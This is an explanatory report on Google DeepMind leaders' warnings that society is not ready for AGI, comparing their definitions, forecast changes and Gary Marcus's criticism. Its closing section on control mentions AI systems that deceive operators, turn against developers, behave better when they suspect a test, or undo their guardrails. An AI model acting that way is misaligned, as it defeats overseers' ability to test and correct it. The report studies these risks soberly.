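# Google DeepMind leaders' claim that society is not ready for AGI

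## Who the speakers are and what they mean by AGI

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet. It builds Gemini, Google's family of large AI models, and has long aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the cognitive work humans can do. In 2024 and 2025 its leaders, chiefly Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, said publicly that AGI might be five to ten years away or less, and that society might not be ready for it. They added that nobody yet understood the risks well enough to measure them. How much weight this warning deserves depends partly on who gives it and partly on what they mean by AGI, and the speakers define AGI differently.

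### The laboratory and its leaders

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported $650 million, according to *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (AFP, in ETV Bharat, 2026). In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI business and does not appear in the rest of this report.

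Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In their notes to staff announcing the change, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis described the new post as freeing him from daily operations to work on the larger questions around AGI. He still advises on models and research, but he no longer runs the laboratory, as he did when he made his statements of 2024 and 2025. He also leads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind in 2021, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

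Koray Kavukcuoglu has run the unit since then, as senior vice president. He had worked there for 13 years and had been its chief technology officer. In that time he started its deep learning team and led work on DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, and WaveNet, which generates speech. He now oversees frontier research, the development of Gemini and the Gemini app. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reports that Kavukcuoglu does not have the title of chief executive and answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. So Kavukcuoglu and Pichai have direct authority over Gemini, while Hassabis has an advisory role.

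Legg co-founded the laboratory and is its chief AGI scientist. He also leads its AGI Safety Council, an internal body that analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. The physicist Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper about military technology. Legg came up with it independently in 2001, when the researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote.

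### Three definitions

Hassabis has the most demanding definition of AGI. In a January 2026 interview at Davos, published in full in Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he defined it as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". He stressed the word "all", which covers the best that any human has done as well as what most people do on an ordinary day. For Hassabis, the system would have to come up with a mathematical conjecture that opens a field, which is harder than proving one. In art, it would have to create a new genre, as Picasso or Mozart did, rather than skilfully imitate known styles. He considers learning almost a defining feature, because by "general" he means able to acquire new knowledge in any domain. He also includes physical intelligence, the control of a body that elite athletes show, and thinks robotics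 still has far to go there.

His test for all this has become known as the Einstein test. In the version that Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported in February 2026, a developer would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and then see whether it could independently arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects, so the system would start with much of the groundwork and would have to make the last and largest step. The written record up to 1911 is tiny compared with the training data for today's models, so a failure might reflect a shortage of text more than a lack of inventiveness. A single later document left in the training set would invalidate a success. The test therefore works better as a statement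 of the standard Hassabis has in mind than as an experiment, and even a clean pass would cover only one of the domains he lists.

Kantrowitz objected that a system that could do all those things would surely be a superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans such as Einstein and Feynman have done each of them with human brains, however rarely. He reserves "superintelligence" for systems that can do things no human brain can, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. His reply is consistent, but it measures AGI against the best of the whole human species, since no single person has had the abilities of Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic athlete.

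In October 2023, Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that by AGI he means a machine that can do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do", and perhaps more (*Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*). He had earlier tried, in his 2008 doctoral thesis, to define intelligence mathematically as average performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks given more weight. That measure is impossible to compute exactly. It also depends on how simple each task is, which Legg told Patel varies with the idealised computer used to describe the task, and the theory doesn't determine which computer to use. He came to think that human intelligence in a human environment was the natural reference point, because people understand what it is, they know it is possible, and a machine that matched it would transform the economy.

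By December 2025, Legg was distinguishing "minimal AGI" from "full AGI". He described the scale to the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a system reaches minimal AGI when it can do the mental work that most people ordinarily do. Full AGI covers everything human minds can do, including rare feats such as creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence lies beyond that. Legg's full AGI is close to what Hassabis simply calls AGI, except that Hassabis also includes athletic ability.

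Legg's test for minimal AGI also differs from the Einstein test, which requires one spectacular achievement. A system would first have to pass a broad suite of tests of things people can typically do. Teams of people would then search for months, with full access to the details of the system, for an ordinary cognitive task at which it still fails. If they found none, Legg would accept that the system had reached the threshold. He conceded to Patel that some undiscovered gap might remain, but thought a gap nobody could find with effort would make no practical difference.

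The third definition is the company's. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, April 2025), a post on the laboratory's website that Legg co-signed, described AGI as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The important difference from Hassabis's definition is "most" instead of "all". The definition doesn't specify which humans set the standard or whether "most" refers to the number of tasks or their importance, and it doesn't cover physical tasks.

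### The "Levels of AGI" scale

The company's definition builds on a scale that members of the laboratory had published earlier in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), with Legg again a co-author. The paper compares nine existing definitions and concludes that AGI should not be defined by a single threshold. It grades a system on performance, meaning how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does at that standard. A system's general rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on some of them. From Level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so only people fluent in English set the standard for writing English.

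| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Risks that come to the fore |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | None beyond those of existing tools |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Misuse by people; badly executed tasks |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Misuse by people; badly executed tasks; rapid social change |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Economic disruption and the displacement of workers |
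| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Systems that deceive or outwit their operators |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | The same, and a decisive advantage for the first state to get there |

Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at Level 1 and listed no general AI at any higher level. The September 2025 version renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept those placements, so they don't show where the systems of late 2026 would rank. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches many earlier definitions, including Legg's. They place the definition used by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, two levels higher, at "Exceptional", because it describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

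The scale differs from Hassabis's definition of AGI on two points. Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability makes a system more general but should not be a condition of AGI, whereas Hassabis wants it included. They also require a system to do only "most" tasks. They decline to name a percentage but expect it to be very high and probably below 100, because individual humans also have gaps and still count as generally intelligent. They do require metacognition, which includes abilities such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

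The 2023 scale came without a test, and in March 2026 Burnell and colleagues outlined one. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and propose to compare a system's score on each with the scores of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For specialised work, this is a less demanding comparison than the 2023 one with skilled adults, because a system could beat the median adult at legal reasoning and still lose to the median lawyer. They admit that good tests are scarce for several faculties, including learning and metacognition. Creativity, which matters most to Hassabis, is not a separate faculty. They observe that an output counts as creative if it is both new and good, and that whether something entirely new is good is largely a matter of judgement. They propose to measure abilities that contribute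 to creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking, but a high score on those would not show that a system could have found general relativity.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an outside assessment of rival definitions of AGI, praises "Levels of AGI" for treating generality as a separate dimension and for stating exactly what part autonomy plays. It criticizes the scale for having no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks, and for leaving certification and revision tied to the laboratory that wrote it. Burnell and colleagues partly address this criticism by asking for an independent third party to audit the tasks and results. Without such an audit, a company that builds candidate systems also has a large say in whether they qualify as AGI.

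### One system, different verdicts

Suppose a developer releases a system that does most office work about as well as the median office worker. It drafts contracts, reconciles accounts, deals with customers and writes routine software, and it can learn a new procedure from an explanation. It has never proposed a new scientific theory, and when researchers press it for one, it rearranges theories they already know.

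This system has a good claim to be AGI under the April 2025 wording, provided it is also competent at most cognitive tasks outside the office. It would then be a Competent AGI on the 2023 scale. Legg would first want to see the months of hostile testing. If the testers found, say, that it could not remember a colleague's name from one day to the next, that would be the sort of gap he has in mind, since rapid learning of particular facts was one of the abilities he found missing from the models of 2023. If they found no such gap, he would call it minimal AGI but not full AGI. Hassabis would not consider it AGI at all, because it fails the Einstein test, has created no new form of art, and has no body to control.

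The disagreement over what "AGI" means also exists within Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which lists Legg as its last author, uses the term for roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks. It says that a system matching human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, though the rest of the paper sets a much higher bar for that word. This is close to the objection that Kantrowitz raised in Davos and Hassabis rejected.

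The choice of definition matters for readiness. The office system would unsettle the labour market whether or not anyone called it AGI, so a government that waited for a machine that met Hassabis's definition would probably start preparing too late. The definitions also affect how forecasts compare. If Hassabis and Legg named the same year for "AGI", Hassabis would be predicting faster progress, because his definition requires a more capable machine.

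The warning that society is not ready for AGI raises two questions. What do the leaders say a society would need to be ready? And can they consistently say those things are missing while working for a company that is speeding up AGI's development?

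## What the leaders said about readiness and when they expected AGI

People who cite the warning usually cite Hassabis's April 2025 interview with *TIME* magazine, but he had put it more bluntly three years earlier. In an episode of DeepMind's own podcast released on 15 March 2022, about eight months before ChatGPT, the host, Hannah Fry, asked him whether society was ready for AGI. "I don't think, yet," he answered, according to the excerpts in *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022). He seemed to think the problem was mainly a lack of understanding. He said the podcast was partly meant to tell the public what was coming, so that society and "not just the technologists" could start to work out what it wanted to do with these systems.

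In the same conversation, he said he expected AGI within "the next decade or two". Being unready for something ten or twenty years away is not very alarming. The warning has become more urgent since then largely because the forecasts have shortened, so its wording can be fully understood only alongside them.

### The record up to April 2025

There is only weak evidence that DeepMind's leaders were warning about readiness in 2024. In August 2024, Hassabis said that people overestimated what AI could currently do and underestimated its long-term potential, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* reported the following March. He made the same point in spring 2026, telling the podcast *20VC* that AI was "a bit overhyped" for the coming year but "very underappreciated" on a scale of about ten years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO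 Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. A society that expects too little of the next decade will presumably prepare too little for it, but the 2024 remark was about expectations rather than readiness.

He came closer in February 2025, when he spoke to Axios at the AI Action Summit in Paris, an international meeting where the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint statement on AI safety. He said everybody would need to come together to settle how to govern the technology, "hopefully, in time". He added that even if developers got everything right, economists, philosophers and social scientists would need to spend more time on what the world should look like after AGI. He was surprised by how little they discussed this "given the relatively short timelines". He did not say that society was unready, but in both remarks he treated AGI's arrival as more or less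 given and worried about whether the preparation would be finished first.

Hassabis made his famous remark about readiness in an April interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Asked what kept him up at night, he said he worried about international standards and cooperation among countries, companies and researchers during the last steps towards AGI. He said those steps were perhaps five to ten years away, and that he would not be surprised if they came sooner. Either way, he said, AGI was coming very soon, and "I'm not sure society's quite ready for that yet."

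He hedges three times in that sentence, saying he is "not sure" that society is "quite" ready "yet". The hedges may partly be politeness, since British speakers often say "I'm not sure you're ready" to mean that you are not. Even so, the sentence leaves more room than his 2022 answer did for the view that society is nearly ready, or could become ready in the time available.

### How the headline outgrew the sentence

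The Indian broadcaster NDTV published *Google DeepMind CEO On What Keeps Him Up At Night* (2025) with a headline that continued, in quotation marks, "AGI Is Coming, Society's Not Ready". Hassabis did not use those words in the passage NDTV quoted. The article's opening sentence also left out his doubt, saying that he "has warned that society is not ready". Further down, the article quotes his hedged statement almost word for word, in a version that may be closer to his actual speech than *TIME*'s. NDTV's article is dated three days before *TIME*'s, on 24 April, and keeps false starts that *TIME* removed when it condensed and edited the interview, so NDTV may have worked from a recording.

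In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) also added "and we're not ready" to its headline, but the article does not quote him saying this.

In a broader version of the claim, governments, economists and safety researchers are all unprepared. Hassabis touched on each of these in the *TIME* interview, but in answer to separate questions and with different degrees of confidence. He discussed international standards when Perrigo asked about his worries. In another exchange, about whether AI systems would by default deceive people and seek power, he said that "we don't know enough about it yet to actually quantify the risk". He inferred this from disagreement among eminent researchers, and added that there was some evidence that control might prove easier than the most pessimistic of them had thought. When Perrigo asked whether he had a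 plan for disruption in the labour market, Hassabis said he was not sure economists were doing enough serious work on it. He admitted that he had not spent much of his own time on how a society would redistribute wealth after AGI, and probably should.

Together, these answers give a broad picture of unreadiness. Hassabis had begun to combine them himself when, straight after the famous sentence, he referred back to his earlier remarks about controlling the systems and deciding who has access to them. The combination is a reasonable summary of his concerns, but it is less accurate as a report of what he said, because it treats his remarks as equally certain when they ranged from a firm call for international standards to a doubt about how much work economists were doing.

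NDTV added material from outside the interview. It recalled Hassabis's February 2025 proposals for international bodies to oversee AGI, and it described a safety paper that Google DeepMind had published earlier in April as a warning that AGI may "permanently destroy humanity". According to the passages NDTV quoted, AGI is expected to pose a "potential risk of severe harm", and the permanent destruction of humanity is a clear example of such harm. NDTV therefore presented an example as a prediction, in the same article as Hassabis's remark about whether society was quite ready. Fortune (2025) reported that the paper, which Legg co-wrote, did not specifically explain how AGI might cause human extinction, and that most of its 145 pages deal with ways to reduce the risk.

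### Later statements, from Legg's podcast to October 2026

Hassabis did not raise this concern every time he discussed AGI. Six weeks after the *TIME* interview, Burleigh (2025), in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, reported on a conversation with *Wired* in which he described a coming "golden era" of abundance if everything went well. In Burleigh's account, he did not ask whether society was prepared. This headline also overstated his claim. He had said that the laboratory was "dead on track" to create AGI possibly within five to ten years, but the headline gave only the five-year figure.

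Legg gave the most specific version of the warning. On the Google DeepMind podcast of 11 December 2025, he told Fry about a talk he had given to the vice-chancellors of the Russell Group, an association of leading British universities. He had asked them to make every faculty and department take AGI seriously and consider what it would mean for its subject, because human intelligence is important in nearly all of those subjects. He said law, medicine, education, engineering and finance would need to reconsider how they worked once machine intelligence was cheap and plentiful, and that "nowhere near enough people" were thinking about this.

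Legg was more specific than Hassabis, who had spoken of "society", about which people were unready and why. He thought many members of the public were ahead of the experts. People with no technical background, he said, see a system that speaks more languages than they do and explains their tax return, and they ask in what way it is not intelligent. He said specialists like to feel that their own field is deep and special, and often judge AI by something they tried a year ago, which he considers long out of date. Fry compared the situation to March 2020, when epidemiologists were warning about Covid and the pubs were still full. Legg said it did feel a bit like that, but he added that ignoring predictions of enormous change is usually sensible because most of them come to nothing. He wanted people to look at the causes behind this one.

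In January 2026 Hassabis appeared at Davos with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival laboratory Anthropic, in a session called "The Day After AGI". He said that once AGI had arrived, "we would be in uncharted territory", according to the World Economic Forum, which published the session as a podcast. The phrase describes uncertainty about the period after AGI, rather than a failure to prepare for it.

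Hassabis's language became much more urgent in May 2026. He closed his appearance at Google's annual developer conference by saying that people would look back and realise they had been standing "in the foothills of the singularity". The singularity is a term from science fiction and futurism for a technological break beyond which ordinary expectations no longer hold, and Hassabis used it for the era around the arrival of AGI. In a conversation at Stanford University the same week, he told its president, Jonathan Levin, that he had chosen the phrase because society needed to hear it and "we don't have long to prepare" (McDowell 2026, transcript published 18 June). Later he called such talks "a bit of a call to arms".

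In a May 2026 interview with Axios, he said that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, would serve over the next year as "a practice run" for AGI. He described Mythos, an Anthropic model whose abilities had caught businesses and governments off guard, as probably "a good warning shot across the bow". He also said his economist friends were "still not taking this seriously enough". The article's most direct statement, that Mythos showed "we're not prepared" for how quickly AI is advancing, is in Axios's narration, not a direct quotation.

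Hassabis reportedly gave another warning about readiness in the autumn, at an AI summit in Dublin. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) relays a report by the site Trending Topics that he warned of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. If the report is accurate, this warning was more concrete than anything in the *TIME* interview because it included a deadline and a consequence. It was also specifically about security and did not depend on AGI having arrived.

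### A condition, a call to hurry or a description

"Society is not ready for AGI" can mean that AGI should wait until society is ready, that other people should hurry to prepare, or just that society is unprepared now. If Hassabis means that AGI should wait, he accepts that somebody, perhaps Google, should hold back. If he means that others should hurry, most of the work falls to governments, universities and economists. If he is only describing the situation, that alone doesn't call for anyone to act, though he is hardly a neutral observer because he helps to build the technology.

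In his first answer of 2022, Hassabis described the situation and then mildly appealed for public discussion. He also began the *TIME* sentence with a description, but turned it into a call by saying that "we need to think that through". It is unclear whether "we" meant the laboratories, the governments or everybody. The "uncharted territory" remark at Davos was purely descriptive.

Most of the other statements are calls to hurry. In February 2025 Hassabis wanted people to come together in time. Legg wanted every university department to get to work. In May 2026 Hassabis told Axios that he had picked terms that were "a little bit provocative", partly to create more urgency among governments, economists and the public. At Stanford he said he thought technologists were already taking the matter seriously and the rest of society now had to, which puts most of the remaining work on people outside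 technology.

In the same conversation, he also criticized his own field. He said that the pace of progress was "running ahead of the understanding of it" and that the leading scientists would not agree on even a short list of necessary checks. He blamed this unreadiness inside the laboratories partly on the race between them.

Hassabis admitted that he used provocative language for effect, so "foothills of the singularity" is weaker evidence of how worried he is than his plainer statements. But he was talking about his choice of terms, and he did not say that he had adjusted his forecasts to frighten anyone. At Stanford he criticised other AI leaders for being "way too certain" and thought the public might suspect ulterior motives, such as raising money, behind some of their messages. Listeners can reasonably suspect him too, because talk of an approaching new era also advertises his company's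 products. However, Levin remarked that Google's press team might not have been thrilled with the "foothills" line, and Hassabis was already saying that society was unready before the chatbot boom.

The condition that society must be ready first has the least support. In November 2022 Hassabis told Perrigo that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things", which is advice to take care and doesn't require society to be ready. On the 2022 podcast he accepted that a pause might be right as AGI came near, but its purpose was to let scientists analyse the systems and establish their limits. He didn't tie the pause to whether the public, economists or governments were ready.

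At Stanford he went further. He said that if he had a magic wand, he would have preferred researchers to build AGI in something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, testing and understanding each step, even if it arrived "maybe 10 years later". He spoke of this slower route with regret, as something commercial competition had already made impossible, and did not propose returning to it. Nearly all the requests he makes of people now are to hurry.

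### The forecasts

Hassabis's forecasts have moved in both directions since 2022. In an interview in January 2025 he said that AGI was "probably three to five years away", but by March he was saying five to ten. He repeated that range until January 2026. Tom's Guide reports that he gave it in an interview with Axios in December 2025, and TeamDay's summary of the interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, notes that he set a high bar for AGI. His latest forecast appears in *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a profile from *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that Mint republished in October 2026. According to the profile, he had thought earlier in the year that AGI was three to five years away and now expected it within two to three. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said.

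The table gives each forecast in calendar years, counted from the year he or Legg made it.

| Date | Speaker and source | Standard for AGI | Forecast | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Legg, in *DeepMind: The Podcast* | Not specified | About a 50-50 chance around "2030-ish" | About 2030 |
| March 2022 | Hassabis, in *DeepMind: The Podcast* | Not specified | Within "the next decade or two" | By 2032 to 2042 |
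| October 2023 | Legg, in Patel | What people can typically do | Around 2028 | About 2028 |
| January 2025 | Hassabis, interview | Robust on all cognitive tasks | 3 to 5 years | 2028–2030 |
| March 2025 | Hassabis, in The Decoder | All human capabilities | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 |
| April 2025 | Hassabis, in Perrigo | All human cognitive capabilities | 5 to 10 years, perhaps sooner | 2030–2035 |
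| December 2025 | Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | A high bar | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 |
| December 2025 | Legg, in Google DeepMind | Minimal AGI | 50 percent by 2028 | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Legg, in Google DeepMind | Full AGI | 3 to 6 years after minimal AGI | 2031–2034, if minimal AGI comes in 2028 |
| January 2026 | Hassabis, in Kantrowitz | All human cognitive capabilities, plus physical intelligence | 5 to 10 years | 2031–2036 |
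| Spring 2026 | Hassabis, in The Decoder | Not specified | "Very good chance" within 5 years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | Hassabis, in McDowell | "Really general" AI | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Hassabis, in Mint | The full cognitive range of the human brain | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 |

His May 2026 estimate is often dated to June, when Stanford published the transcript. The automatic transcription also printed "2030 plus or minus a year" as "20, 30 plus or minus a year", which makes no sense given his statement that AGI was only a few years away. In the same month, he similarly told Axios that he broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now considered 2029 possible.

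The passage of time accounts for some of the shortening. The October profile came eighteen months after the *TIME* interview, so if Hassabis had kept the same calendar estimate, his "five to ten years" would have become three and a half to eight and a half. He instead said two to three, which made the early end of his range a year and a half earlier and the late end five and a half years earlier. The change at the late end matters more for readiness, because his estimate in *TIME* allowed for as much as a decade to prepare and his later one does not.

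When Perrigo mentioned in April 2025 that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AGI during Donald Trump's presidency, Hassabis called such timelines "ultra-short" and said that some of the difference between forecasts came from people watering down the definition of AGI, perhaps to raise money. As of October 2026, the early end of Hassabis's own range is two years away, in October 2028, which is before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

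Legg's forecast has changed much less. In December 2025 he told Fry that he still gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, and that the same date was on his blog from 2009. He thought minimal AGI might be one year away or five, and guessed about two. He expected full AGI, which is comparable to what Hassabis means by AGI, several years later. Fortune also reported that 2028 had been his median for decades, although a forecast from 2009 would make that about a decade and a half. In February 2022 he gave a slightly later date, "2030-ish", but also said that AGI might take three decades.

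In the winter of 2025–26, the two founders' forecasts were fairly close. Legg expected full AGI between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028, and Hassabis's January range was 2031 to 2036. By October 2026, Hassabis expected full AGI close to 2028, the date for which Legg had given minimal AGI even odds. Unless Legg has shortened his estimate too, they now disagree about how long it takes to get from minimal to full AGI. Legg allowed three to six years, while Hassabis's dates leave almost no gap if minimal AGI comes in 2028.

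### Marcus's charge of inconsistency

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry's claims, objected sharply to the change in Hassabis's forecast between January and May 2026. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) compares the five to ten years that Hassabis gave at Davos with his Stanford forecast of 2030, plus or minus a year, as if they were the opinions of two different men. Marcus calculated the Davos range as 2031 to 2036, which overlaps with the Stanford range only in 2031. He sided wholly with Hassabis's Davos position, including its definition of AGI, and predicted that AGI would not arrive this decade.

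Hassabis may not have meant these figures as firm limits. He told Perrigo that his expectation was "like a probability distribution", so he could have been describing the middle of the same distribution on one occasion and its early part on another. But he seldom says how probable his range is, which makes his forecasts hard to check. The two statements need not conflict if "five to ten years" covers only half of the probability, since much of the rest could fall before 2031, but they do conflict if it covers nearly all of it.

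There is little sign that he lowered his standard for AGI. In the October profile, he still requires the full cognitive range of the human brain. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) reports that he was still posing a version of the Einstein test, this time asking whether a system with knowledge up to 1901 could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. The physical intelligence requirement he added at Davos appears in neither account. Dropping it would bring the date forward somewhat, but he hasn't said he dropped it.

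The simplest explanation is that he changed his mind. Axios reported in May that his forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path, and he pointed to agents that were beginning to work. At Stanford he said that several things were coming together sooner than he had expected. By October he was openly saying that he kept revising his estimate. Marcus's joke about two men is unfair on this point, because a forecaster who responds to evidence deserves less criticism than one who never does.

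Marcus has a better case on the reasons for the change. In January Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning (the ability to go on learning after training), memory and long-term planning. In the spring he told *20VC* that continual learning, planning, memory and consistency were still missing. Tom's Guide reports that he named similar gaps in an April interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator. So Hassabis shortened his forecast by years while his list of unsolved problems stayed about the same. He may have good grounds for thinking that researchers will solve them sooner, and he sees work inside Google that outsiders do not. But outsiders can't check a revision based on a general sense of momentum, as they could if he had pointed to a missing ability that a system had since acquired.

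Hassabis's claim to have followed a steady plan is less well supported. He told *20VC* that Legg had predicted in 2010 that AGI would take twenty years, and that "we're pretty much on track". That would put AGI in 2030, which matches the centre of the May 2026 forecast and Legg's "2030-ish" from 2022. The other forecasts fit less well. In March 2022, with eight years of the plan left, Hassabis spoke of a decade or two. A little over a year later, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) reported him as saying that human-level AI might be just a few years away, though that phrase comes from a headline, and headlines on this subject have been unreliable. In his 2025 interviews from March onwards, 2030 was the earliest year in his range. In January 2026 his range began after 2030, and in October it ended before 2030.

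Over 2025 and 2026, Hassabis's forecasts for AGI moved from 2028–2030 to 2031–2036 and then back to 2028–2029. "On track since 2010" is therefore wrong as a description of his forecasts, although they were never far from 2030. It is fair as a description of the company's ambition, since a plan can stay roughly on schedule while estimates of its end date change. A reader commenting on Marcus's post complained that AGI, like nuclear fusion, will always be five to ten years away. That was a fair description of what Hassabis said for most of 2025, but since the spring of 2026 he has given dates close enough that he could be proved wrong within a few years.

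The October profile makes the latest change in his forecast look smaller than it was. It starts from a range of three to five years, which matches what he said in May (then 2029 to 2031), and omits the five to ten years he gave at Davos in January. Free Press Journal called the exact trajectory disputed, noting that other outlets had reported longer ranges from Davos and from a February summit in India. Between January and October, the middle of his range moved from mid-2033 to the spring of 2029, a shift of more than four years. The latest date in his October range was earlier than the earliest date in his January range.

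## Readiness as technical safety: whether AGI could be controlled

Much of the preparation Hassabis asks for falls to governments, economists and universities, but keeping AGI under control is mainly the job of the companies that build it. If they can't, good laws and well-prepared schools will not help much. Hassabis described what control would require in his April 2025 interview with Perrigo, shortly before his remark about society. Google DeepMind had published a research plan for the problem at the start of that month, and has since twice revised its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release.

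### What developers would have to be able to do

When Perrigo asked about the worst case, Hassabis named two worries. One was that bad actors, from individuals to rogue nations, would use the technology to cause harm, since a system that can find cures can also find toxins. The other was the risk from AGI itself as it becomes more autonomous. He asked how people could stay in charge of such systems, interpret what they are doing and give them guardrails "not movable by very highly capable systems that are self improving".

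By this account, developers are ready when they can direct their systems, understand them, restrain them in ways the systems cannot undo, and prevent malicious people from using them dangerously. Restraints that a system cannot undo are probably the hardest to achieve. A developer can test a safeguard against its current system, but if that system can improve itself, the safeguard must also hold against a successor that nobody has tested, and a good record so far doesn't show that it will.

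Restricting access is also hard because Hassabis wants scientists to have the same abilities he wants to deny to attackers, which he called "a really hard conundrum to solve". He also pointed out that anyone in the world can use an open-source model for anything. Google's restrictions apply only to Google's models, so this part of the criterion also depends on standards shared between developers.

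Hassabis did not say how reliable these safeguards have to be. No safeguard is perfect, so a usable criterion for readiness must specify a tolerable failure rate, and setting that rate would require measuring the risk.

### Why the risk has no number yet

Hassabis argued that nobody can yet quantify the risk, since leading researchers disagree about it. He also told Perrigo that the right answer was somewhere in the middle and that the risk was still significant. These statements are slightly inconsistent, because calling a risk significant is already a claim about its size. He probably meant that the risk is large enough to justify a lot of research, though he has no figure he would defend.

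Disagreement among experts is weak evidence that a risk can't be measured, since some of them may simply be wrong. A better reason becomes clear when one tries to work out the number. For deliberate misuse, a rough formula would be:

expected severe incidents per year = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards × chance that a successful attempt leads to severe harm

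Developers can estimate the middle term by hiring people to attack their own safeguards, a practice called red teaming. Suppose testers get through in 2 of every 1,000 tries. If each try is independent, an attacker who makes ten has about a 2 percent chance of getting through at least once, while an attacker who makes a thousand has about an 86 percent chance. The same test result could be reassuring or alarming, depending on how persistent attackers are. It also doesn't show whether what the testers obtained would be enough to carry out an attack.

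Google DeepMind researchers acknowledge in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The risk from a system that turns against its developers is even harder to estimate, because one would need to know how often it would try, and a system that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

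Engineers estimate how often most technologies fail by observing failures. Shah and colleagues reject that method for harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole, because the first incident could be the disaster. They compare the problem to one faced by the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a trained model will do. Until they have one, quantifying the risk requires measuring what models can do, how often they misbehave when they don't suspect a test, how often safeguards catch the misbehavior, and how much harm follows when the safeguards fail.

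Hassabis wants this research done ahead of time, but Shah and colleagues note that precautions taken on little evidence are more likely to be useless or counterproductive, a problem they call an "evidence dilemma." They therefore work now on dangers they can foresee and leave more speculative ones until the evidence improves. This approach is reasonable only if evidence of the later dangers appears early enough to act on.

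### The assumptions behind the research plan

Their thirty-author paper, which NDTV presented as a prediction of extinction, calls itself a roadmap with many problems still unsolved. It plans for "Exceptional AGI", the second-highest level on the scale of Morris and colleagues.

One of the plan's five assumptions is that developers will keep building AI roughly as they do now, with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. Shah and colleagues also see nothing that would stop progress at the human level, so they do not rely on human supervisors alone. They are very uncertain about dates but find it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030. They therefore favour methods that a developer could add to its current models at short notice, even where slower research might offer firmer guarantees.

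Shah and colleagues' remaining assumptions concern the speed of progress. AI systems that do AI research might build better systems, which would do still more research, so progress could keep accelerating. But they also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that abilities will not jump without a matching increase in computing power and research effort. This would allow a laboratory to test its methods on each generation of models and fix what fails before the next.

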